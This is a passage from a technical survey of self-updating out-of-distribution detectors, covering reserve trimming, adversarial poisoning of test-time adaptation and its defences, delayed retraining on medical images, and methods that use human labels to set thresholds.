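Removing the most suspicious examples from the reserve can do more harm than the outliers did. If the reserve had no outliers and a team removed the lowest-scoring 50 of 1,000 examples, a threshold that flags 10% of the remaining 950 would be at their 95th-lowest score. That score was the 145th-lowest of the original 1,000, so the false-alarm rate would be 14.5%.

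Wang (2026) explains in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* that trimming produces a reserve that matches neither the contaminated data nor the clean data. Trimming helps if the rule for removing examples catches a much larger share of outliers than of ID examples and is unrelated to the score being calibrated. If a reserve is 5% outliers and the rule keeps 95% of ID examples but only 30% of outliers, the contamination falls to 1.6%. But trimming by the detector's own score removes the part of the ID data that determines the threshold.

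Label-Trim, the method of Bashari and colleagues, asks a person to label the 50 lowest-scoring examples in the reserve and removes only the confirmed outliers. These are the average results with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, six kinds of outlier and a false-alarm target of 1%:

| Treatment of the reserve | False alarms, 1% contamination | False alarms, 5% contamination | Relative detection, 5% contamination |
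| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Remove the lowest scores without labels | 1.7% | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label 50 random examples, keep only the ID ones | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Label-Trim with 50 labels | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Remove every outlier (infeasible) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Removing examples without labelling them first caught the most outliers, but only by raising far too many false alarms. The small reserve of randomly chosen examples flagged nothing because its lowest possible p-value is 1/51 (about 2%), above the 1% target. Label-Trim also labels only 50 examples, but it chooses the ones that affect the threshold most and keeps the rest of the large reserve.

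Its guarantee requires the number of labels to be at most α(*n* + 1) for a reserve of *n* examples, so 50 labels and a 1% target require at least 4,999 examples. It also assumes that the ID examples in the reserve still resemble current ones. If they don't, removing the outliers leaves a clean but outdated reserve, and the team needs labels from the current stream. For prediction sets, *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a minimum number of such labels when nothing limits how the data can change.

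## Attackers who write part of the stream

An attacker can fool a frozen detector, for example by altering a picture until its features resemble those of in-distribution data, but this affects only the attacker's own inputs. When a detector updates itself on the stream, anyone who can submit inputs also has some influence on how it classifies other people's inputs.

Some methods normalise or compare inputs across a batch, so an attacker's inputs can change the results for the other inputs in that batch. This effect ends with the batch. Many methods also retain changes such as new weights, bank entries or a threshold, and the effect then extends to all later inputs.

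### What the attacker knows and how much they send

Security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. Three levels of knowledge matter here:

- An insider can read the current weights and the other inputs in the batch. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, gave their attacker this much access.
- An outsider who recognizes a public model knows its original weights but not the updated ones, and sees outputs only for their own inputs. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, chose this attacker as the more realistic one.
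- An outsider facing a private model sees only outputs. Wu and colleagues expect attacks to be harder in this case and leave it to future work.

The study by Su and colleagues is less realistic about the attacker's share of the stream. Their attacker supplies half of the whole stream by default, whereas the attacker in the main tests of Wu and colleagues supplied between 2.5% and 20% of a batch. The main results of Su and colleagues therefore don't show what an outsider could do with 1% of the stream. Limiting queries per user wouldn't help much against their attacker, who can prepare inputs offline on a copy of the public model.

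### Changing the label of someone else's image

Wu and colleagues attacked six ways of adapting a classifier, including Tent. In the main test, the attacker picks one image that somebody else submitted and tries to make the classifier give it a particular wrong label, without touching the image itself. Each batch had 200 inputs. These are the success rates:

| Images | Attacker's inputs | Re-estimated means and variances only | Tent |
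| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% |

The method with no training was the easiest to attack. It carries nothing over between batches, which protects it on long streams, but every input in a batch affects the means and variances that the network uses for the others.

The attacker can also try to degrade predictions in general. Controlling 10% of an ImageNet-C batch was enough to raise the same method's error on untouched images from 47.8% to 79.0%. A less noticeable version of the attack on CIFAR-10-C changed the chosen image's predicted label more than 75% of the time and lowered accuracy on the other images by only about two points, which an operator who watches average accuracy could easily miss. On ImageNet-C, attacks that altered 32 images per batch almost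 imperceptibly succeeded close to 100% of the time.

The most useful defence was to rely less on the batch. Wu and colleagues mixed the batch's statistics with those from training:

> mean used = τ × training mean + (1 − τ) × batch mean

and did the same for the variance. (One sentence in the paper reverses the meaning of τ, but the results fit the formula.) With τ = 0.6 and a network trained to resist small alterations, the success rate of 20 attacker inputs on ImageNet-C fell to about 20%, with little loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues say that an attacker with more inputs may still succeed. Methods that predict each input independently avoid the problem, though they usually adapt less well.

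### Lasting damage under tighter limits

Su and colleagues placed the attacker's batches between those of other users, so any damage had to come from lasting changes to the model. They also ruled out delivering all the hostile inputs before ordinary use begins, as an earlier attack called TePA does. The table shows the error on other users' images, without an attack and under whichever of the tested attacks did most harm when spread evenly over the stream:

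| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen network | 43.8% | 43.8% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% | – | – |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

ROID keeps blending the updated network with the original one. On ImageNet-C, every method still beat the frozen network when attackers wrote half of the stream. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent became far worse than the frozen network and EATA slightly worse, while CoTTA and ROID barely changed.

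Su and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated the risk. A version of Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted to the tighter limits, raised Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to only 26.0%. Their conclusion seems right for average error, but they don't measure attacks on a single chosen image, which were the most effective ones in the earlier work.

Like the 50% share, the pixel limit favours the attacker. Su and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the limit for the almost imperceptible images above. A person who looked at the inputs would probably notice the changes.

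They then added protections one at a time to plain entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C and ran two attacks. In one, the network is unsure about the attacker's inputs. In the other, it is confident and wrong. These are the errors on other users' images:

| Protection | Attack with uncertain inputs | Attack with confidently misclassified inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Skip uncertain predictions | 35.9% | 46.2% |
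| Also require consistent predictions on altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also learn from a slowly averaged teacher | 19.8% | 20.2% |
| Random weight restoration only | 50.7% | 29.7% |

A confidence filter does little against the second attack, because the attacker chooses inputs that pass it. All three protections together brought the error close to the 19.7% that Tent had without an attack. Adding random restoration did not improve it further.

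Su and colleagues used the same two attacks against every combination, so an attack designed for the full set of protections might do better. The length of the stream is also a concern, because an attacker can keep sending inputs for as long as the model is in use. CoTTA held up well in these tests but collapsed on much longer streams even without an attacker.

### What carries over to outlier detectors

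Both studies attacked classifiers and measured classification errors. Their results probably apply most directly to detectors that retrain the network, such as AUTO. A detector with a frozen network can't lose classification accuracy in this way, but its outputs may still depend on other people's inputs. OODD updates its queue before it scores a batch, and UniEnt and ReNC sort inputs by comparing them with the rest of the batch.

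An attacker might want the detector to accept a particular outlier, or to flag so many ordinary inputs that the operator switches it off. An attacker could also fill a bank that has a fixed number of slots. For example, a burst of very strange inputs could fill all 128 slots of OODD's CIFAR-10 queue. Entries don't expire, so milder outliers could then never enter, and OODD would probably lose most of its advantage over a frozen detector. AdaNeg is less exposed because its bank has little influence on the final score.

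### Capping how far the stream can move a detector

Computer security researchers studied this problem long before anyone adapted neural networks at test time. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a detector that averages its last *n* accepted inputs and flags anything further than a radius *r* from that average. The attacker knows everything about the detector and wants it to accept a particular hostile input outside the radius.

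Each input that the detector accepts lies within *r* of the centre, so it can move the centre by at most *r*/*n*. An attacker who supplies every input can therefore move the centre up to *i*/*n* radii with *i* inputs. With a window of 1,000, moving it by five radii takes 5,000 inputs. If the detector instead averages over all past inputs, the centre is much harder to move, because each new input counts for less than the last. The same attack would need at least 1,000 × (*e*⁵ − 1), or about 147,000 inputs. But the detector also becomes slow to follow legitimate changes.

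The attack was practical on real web traffic. When the window held 250 ordinary requests, the attacker had to replace at most 35% of them to get the detector to accept the hostile request.

Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic changes the result completely. Ordinary inputs keep pulling the centre back towards its starting point, and they pull harder the further it has moved. If the attacker sends a fraction ν of the inputs, the push and the pull balance when

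> ν = (1 − ν) × displacement, so displacement = ν/(1 − ν)

where the displacement is an average, measured in radii. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only 0.05 radii, however long they continue. Moving it by a full radius takes half of the traffic, the share that Su and colleagues gave their attacker.

This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting the ordinary inputs. If the centre moves far enough, it starts to reject some of them, and those no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second safeguard, which restores a safe state and pauses updating when the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The average displacement then can't exceed

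> (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν = 5% and α = 1%, this is 0.063 radii, only slightly more than before.

The bound protects less against a hostile input that starts just outside the radius, because that input needs only a small displacement. It also holds only if the ordinary inputs stay centred where they were, so it doesn't cover drift in the known classes. An operator can measure false alarms only on inputs known to be ordinary, and so again needs a reserve of them.

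### Does a frozen reserve stop every attack?

Balachandran presents WARDEN as a continuation of this work. WARDEN's gate compares each input with a frozen reserve and does not use the bank. The 2026 study proves that WARDEN's limits on wrong entries and false alarms hold for any outliers an attacker chooses. The attacker may know the code, the reserve and the whole history of the stream, and may choose the number, position and features of the outliers.

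The bound holds because an entry in the outlier bank is wrong only if it is ID, and the attacker can't change which ID inputs can pass the gate. That depends on the input itself and the reserve, and the attacker controls neither. Hostile inputs can affect which qualifying ID inputs the gate stores, but the bound already counts all of them.

The guarantee says nothing about missed outliers, and these were what the attack in the study increased. Balachandran made the outliers' features more and more like those of known ID examples, in 12 settings with clustered streams that were 5% or 10% OOD:

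| Attack strength | ID inputs flagged | Outliers caught | WARDEN's highest impurity | Impurity without a gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.8% | 61.5% | 0.008 | 0.913 |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 21.6% | 0 | 0.917 |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 4.1% | 0 | 0.920 |
| 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.4% | 0 | 0.923 |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 0.4% | 0 | 0.928 |

At half strength, WARDEN flagged outliers about as often as ID inputs. At higher strengths, it flagged outliers less than a tenth as often, because they looked more typical than real ID inputs.

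The two-world theorem only sets an upper limit on detection, and that limit is above 50% at these OOD shares, so it doesn't support Balachandran's claim that this is an unavoidable floor. A simpler explanation is that the attack would fool any detector that relies on these features, whether or not it updates.

The test therefore gives little evidence about attacks that work through updating. WARDEN's impurity fell to zero because the disguised outliers couldn't pass the gate, so the test included no attempt to fill the bank with harmful entries. The ungated bank was already over 91% ID before the attack began, which left little room to make it worse. The attack also changed features directly, whereas a real attacker would have to produce an image or text with those features. Balachandran says that optimised attacks on the inputs themselves, like those of Su and colleagues, remain untested.

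The definition of a wrong entry leaves another gap. An attacker could submit genuine but unusual photographs of trucks. If these count as ID, the proof no longer applies, because the attacker chose them and they don't resemble the reserve. If they count as the attacker's contamination, the bound holds, but only because it doesn't count them as wrong entries. Either way, trucks could end up in the bank of outliers. WARDEN stores at least nine inputs from a batch or none, so the attacker would have to get several in at once.

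The 5% limit on false alarms also applies to the average over all ID inputs. With ten equally common classes, WARDEN's bank check could flag half of all trucks and no other ID inputs, and the guarantee would still hold.

This guarantee doesn't cover CDC, the study's method for setting a threshold from the stream. Suppose the known classes haven't changed and an attacker fills half of a 4,000-input window with inputs that look like typical ID data. CDC would then estimate that there are no outliers and flag 7.8% of the window. Nearly all of the flagged inputs would be other people's ID inputs, so the false-alarm rate would be about 16% instead of the intended 10%. If the attacker supplied only a fifth of the window, the rate would stay just below 10%. The version of CDC with a preset maximum OOD share avoids this problem as long as hostile inputs and other outliers together stay below that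 maximum.

The gate's guarantee also holds only if the attacker can't write to the reserve. If an operator automatically refreshed an ageing reserve from the stream, the attacker could write to it.

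## Slower updates: delayed retraining and a few human labels

If a detector updates on every input, nobody has time to check one update before the next builds on it. A team could instead store the stream for a few weeks, train a new version offline and test it before release. The team could also ask people to label some of the inputs. In the worst case, labels are the only way to tell drift in the known classes from an influx of outliers.

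### Retraining in rounds

Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied delayed retraining on medical images. Each round has three steps:

1. The current detector runs unchanged while the system stores the inputs it receives.
2. The current detector labels every input stored so far as ID or OOD, using a threshold that accepts 95% of the original training data.
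3. A new detector trains on these pseudo-labelled inputs together with the original data, then replaces the old one.

WOODS also trains on saved inputs, but it does so once and never labels them individually.

The detector that Doorenbos and colleagues propose, CSO, has no special loss for uncertain labels. It uses two weights to limit their influence. The first weight, λ, appears in a score based on distances:

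> score(*x*) = λ × distance to suspected outliers − distance to ID examples

Each distance is the average distance to the two nearest examples, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. To set λ, CSO repeatedly resamples the suspected outliers and measures how much their estimated spread changes. With only a few outliers, the estimates are unstable and λ stays close to 0, but it can rise to 1 as more arrive.

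The second weight sets how much an ordinary neural network, which learns to separate the two groups, contributes to the final score. This weight is the number of suspected outliers divided by 300, up to a maximum of 1. With 30 suspected outliers, the network contributes 10%.

This caution matters even when every label is correct. In a test with one CIFAR-10 class as the known class, a frozen detector based on the same kind of distance averaged an AUROC of 0.860. Adding five real outliers without λ lowered the average to 0.847, but adding five with λ raised it to 0.912.

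However, neither weight measures whether the labels are right. If one X-ray machine produces a hundred unusual but healthy scans and the detector flags them all, the scans will resemble each other and give stable estimates, so CSO would give them more weight.

### What the rounds achieved

Doorenbos and colleagues used healthy chest X-rays, finger X-rays and healthy retinal photographs as the known data. The outliers were diseased chests, other body parts and eyes with severe diabetic retinopathy. Each test had five or ten rounds of 50 or 100 images, and 10% or 20% of the images were OOD. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the rounds:

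| Method | Chest | Finger | Retina | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MahaAD (frozen) | 0.853 | 0.908 | 0.781 | 0.847 |
| Neural network retrained each round | 0.740 | 0.843 | 0.803 | 0.795 |
| MDiff (MahaAD with suspected outliers) | 0.830 | 0.913 | 0.827 | 0.857 |
| AdaODD | 0.870 | 0.886 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| CSO | 0.909 | 0.918 | 0.831 | 0.886 |

Retraining in rounds can make detection worse, since the plain neural network did worse on average than the frozen detector. MDiff gives the clearest estimate of what the stored inputs add, because it uses the same kind of distance as MahaAD. It gained only 0.010 on average and did worse on chest X-rays.

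CSO's lead over MahaAD reflects both its rounds of updating and its better initial distance score, which beat MahaAD by 0.016 on CIFAR-10 before any updating. The comparison doesn't include a frozen version of CSO, so it's unclear how much of the gain on medical images comes from the updates. Doorenbos and colleagues do report that CSO improved over the rounds on chest X-rays.

With only ten real outliers among its stored inputs, CSO also did far better than a classifier trained on 50,000 unrelated images as stand-in outliers, especially on medical data.

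The lowest OOD share in these experiments was 5%, or ten outliers among 200 stored inputs. If the threshold flagged 5% of the ID inputs and caught every outlier, about half of the suspected outliers would be ID. CSO still beat the frozen MahaAD at this share, by 0.025 on one set of outliers and 0.091 on another. At a 1% share, 83% of the suspected outliers would be ID by the same calculation, and nobody has tested CSO at that share.

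### How one version's mistakes reach the next

Each new version relabels all the stored inputs, so in principle it can correct its predecessor's errors. OODD, by contrast, keeps each entry in its bank until a more extreme input displaces it.

In practice, the distance score is biased towards the old labels. Suppose a healthy X-ray is 10 units from each of its two nearest ID examples, and 12 and 14 units from its two nearest suspected outliers. With λ = 1, its score is 13 − 10 = 3. If the previous version labelled the X-ray OOD, it now belongs to the set of suspected outliers and is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. The average distance to the outliers falls to (0 + 12)/2 = 6, and the score falls to −4. If the previous label was ID, the average distance to the ID examples falls to 5, and the score rises to 8.

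The printed formula does not exclude an image from its own neighbours, though the code may do so. Leaving each image out when relabelling it would remove the resulting bias, but it wouldn't help with a group of similar mistakes, because those images would still be one another's neighbours. The neural network can also carry mistakes forward, since each round starts from the previous round's weights.

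Doorenbos and colleagues don't report how many pseudo-labels were wrong in each round. A team using this method could estimate that number by labelling a random sample of the stored inputs before each retraining. It could also hold out a set of known ID examples and reject any new version that flags more of them than the old one does.

### What keeping the original data protects and costs

The original training data protects against forgetting because every version is retrained on it, with labels known to be correct. A kind of healthy scan stays in the training set even if it doesn't appear for several months. In the chest X-ray test, the 4,261 original images far outnumber the 500 stored ones. Scheduled resets also return the detector to a known starting point, but they discard what it has learned since.

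The original data doesn't prevent healthy scans from entering the outlier set, where they count as evidence that similar scans are outliers. It also contains no information about how healthy scans look on a new machine.

Keeping the images requires little storage at this scale. The largest of the three datasets has 25,809 retinal photographs, which take up about 3.9 GB uncompressed at 224 × 224 pixels. Storing only the features used to compute the distance score would take about 100 MB, but training the neural network requires the images themselves because it uses randomly altered copies of them.

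Privacy is likely to be a bigger obstacle, though Doorenbos and colleagues don't discuss it. If the hospital retrains the detector, it needs the developer's training images, which came from other patients. If the developer retrains it, the hospital has to send out its own patients' scans. Either way, someone keeps a growing archive of scans for longer than the original diagnosis requires. Deleting a patient's scan also doesn't remove its influence from versions of the detector already trained on it.

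### Limiting missed outliers with human labels

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) leaves the score unchanged and uses human labels to set the threshold. Its "false positives" are outliers that the detector accepts as ID, and the method aims to keep these at or below 5% of all outliers. It does not limit false alarms, which CDC controls.

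A person labels every input that the detector flags and a random 20% of the inputs that it accepts. Each outlier in that sample counts as five. Suppose people confirm 300 outliers among the flagged inputs and find four in the sample of accepted ones. The detector has then missed about 20 of 320 outliers, or 6.3%, and the threshold must rise.

The method adds a safety margin to this estimate and chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the total at or below 5%. The margin shrinks as people find more outliers. Until it falls below 5%, no threshold qualifies, so people label every input. Vishwakarma and colleagues measured this wait on simulated scores:

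| OOD share | Inputs before the detector can accept any unchecked |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5% | 14,167 |
| 5% | 7,054 |
| 10% | 3,549 |
| 20% | 1,770 |

Multiplying the two columns gives about 354 outliers in every row. At a 1% OOD share, people would have to label about 35,000 inputs before the system saved them any work.

Many inputs still need labels after that. If 10% of inputs are OOD and the detector accepts 80% of ID inputs and 5% of outliers, it flags 275 of every 1,000 inputs. Labelling all of those and a fifth of the 725 accepted inputs (145) takes 420 labels. Checking fewer accepted inputs saves labels but gives each outlier found among them more weight, which widens the margin.

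On CIFAR-10, the method kept missed outliers within the limit, while a fixed threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs far exceeded it. The proof assumes that the outliers don't change. It also uses a larger margin than the experiments, where Vishwakarma and colleagues replaced the proof's constants with smaller ones chosen by simulation.

Drift in the known classes doesn't break the limit, because the share of outliers above a given threshold depends only on the outliers. If fog makes trucks score lower, people have more false alarms to label, but the detector misses no more outliers. A new kind of outlier can break the limit, so Vishwakarma and colleagues use only recent labels and test for a change. When the test detects one, the most cautious version of their method starts again with people labelling everything.

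### Learning a better score from the same labels

A better threshold can't fix a poor score, so *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also uses the confirmed outliers to learn a new score. It trains a small network on the classifier's features to separate these outliers from known ID data. It retrains the network after every 100 new outliers at first, and less often later.

ASAT replaces its score only if the new one accepts clearly more ID examples at a threshold that meets the limit on missed outliers. The iterative method of Doorenbos and colleagues has no such test before it deploys a new score. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the stream OOD, ASAT kept missed outliers below 5%. When it started from the energy score, it eventually accepted over 40% more ID inputs than threshold adjustment alone.

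Specialising is a disadvantage just after the outliers change. After a switch from scene photographs to CIFAR-100 images, ASAT at first missed more outliers than the version with a fixed score, then recovered and did better.

The proof covers a different version of ASAT from the one in the experiments. The tested version estimates missed outliers partly from examples the network has trained on, which can make the estimate too low. The proven version uses only outliers found after training, so each new score has to wait for fresh labels. Both versions assume that the human labellers never make mistakes. Yamada and colleagues leave covariate shift to future work.

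### When to ask under a small budget

These methods label a large part of the stream, but *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, September 2026) uses at most one label per batch of 64 and often none. It adapts a classifier to covariate shift, and it first selects when to request a label and then which sample to label.

For each batch, it counts the predictions with low entropy. It asks for a label if this count is high compared with the last 250 batches, on the reasoning that a correction is more reliable when the model already copes fairly well. How high the count must be depends on the budget:

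> share of batches that qualify = target rate + (labels due so far − labels used) / 50

With a target of one label every two batches, the method should have used 100 labels after 200 batches. If it has used 110, the share is 0.5 − 10/50 = 0.3, so it requests a label only if the count is in the top 30%. If it falls more than one label behind the target, it requests one regardless of the count.

Within the batch, the method picks the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly averaged copy of the model. Such an image is one on which the model is still changing. These are the errors of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C:

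| Method | Labels per batch | One continuous stream | Model reset at each new corruption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EATA without its penalty | 0 | 56.9% | 52.0% |
| WISE-ATTA with evenly spaced requests | 0.5 | 54.9% | 53.8% |
| WISE-ATTA | 0.5 | 54.2% | 52.3% |
| WISE-ATTA | 1 | 53.3% | 51.6% |
| HILTTA, an earlier method | 3 | 53.7% | 52.8% |

Better timing lowered the error by 0.7 points on the continuous stream and 1.5 points with resets. The labels themselves helped most on the continuous stream, where mistakes have more time to accumulate. With resets, half a label per batch was not enough to beat EATA with no labels.

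Late labels can be worse than none. On drawings, a vision transformer's error was 66.8% without labels and 58.0% when it received half a label per batch immediately. The error was 67.9% when the labels arrived 50 batches late and 93.0% when they arrived 200 batches late. For a camera that takes one picture per second, 50 batches is less than an hour. The ResNet-50 was much less sensitive to delay, and its error rose from 64.6% to 66.2%. Retraining in rounds avoids this problem because the labels can arrive at any time before the next round.

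None of the streams contained unknown classes, so every image had a correct label that the classifier could learn. On a stream with outliers, the person would sometimes have to answer "none of these", and the training loss has no term for that answer. The timing rule might also work poorly, because a cluster of outliers would probably lower the number of confident predictions and so make a label request less likely when the operator most needs one.

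### A hundred labels for a bank

Measuring how bad a bank is takes far fewer labels than correcting every mistake. Suppose an operator draws 100 entries at random from an OOD bank and a person finds that 14 are truly OOD. The estimate is 14%, with a 95% margin of about

> 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 100) = 0.068

or 7 percentage points. The true share is therefore probably between 7% and 21%, and between 79% and 93% of the bank is ID. That is precise enough to justify emptying it. Halving the margin would take 400 labels but wouldn't change the decision.

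The entries must be a random sample, because the 100 most extreme entries would probably contain a higher share of real outliers than the rest and make the bank look cleaner than it is. WISE-ATTA's labels have the same limitation, because the method picks images for their value in training.

### Why accepted inputs need checking too

An audit of the bank can't reveal outliers that the detector never flagged. The earlier filter flags 575 of 10,000 inputs when the OOD share is 1%. A person who checks all 575 will find 80 outliers, but the other 20 are among the 9,425 accepted inputs. If the filter missed 60 outliers instead, the person would find only 40 and could conclude that outliers had become rarer.

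The person can tell these cases apart only by checking accepted inputs, and must check many of them when outliers are rare. A random sample of 100 accepted inputs would contain 0.2 outliers on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 20, the person would need to check about 1,300.

An operator can get a better estimate from the same number of labels by checking inputs near the threshold more often, as long as each outlier found is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being selected. Every accepted input still needs some chance of being checked, even those with the highest scores. Otherwise the estimate will miss any kind of outlier that the detector confidently accepts.

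The same labels can refresh an ageing reserve if they cover flagged inputs as well as accepted ones. Using only accepted inputs would cause extra false alarms, as trimming a reserve by score does.
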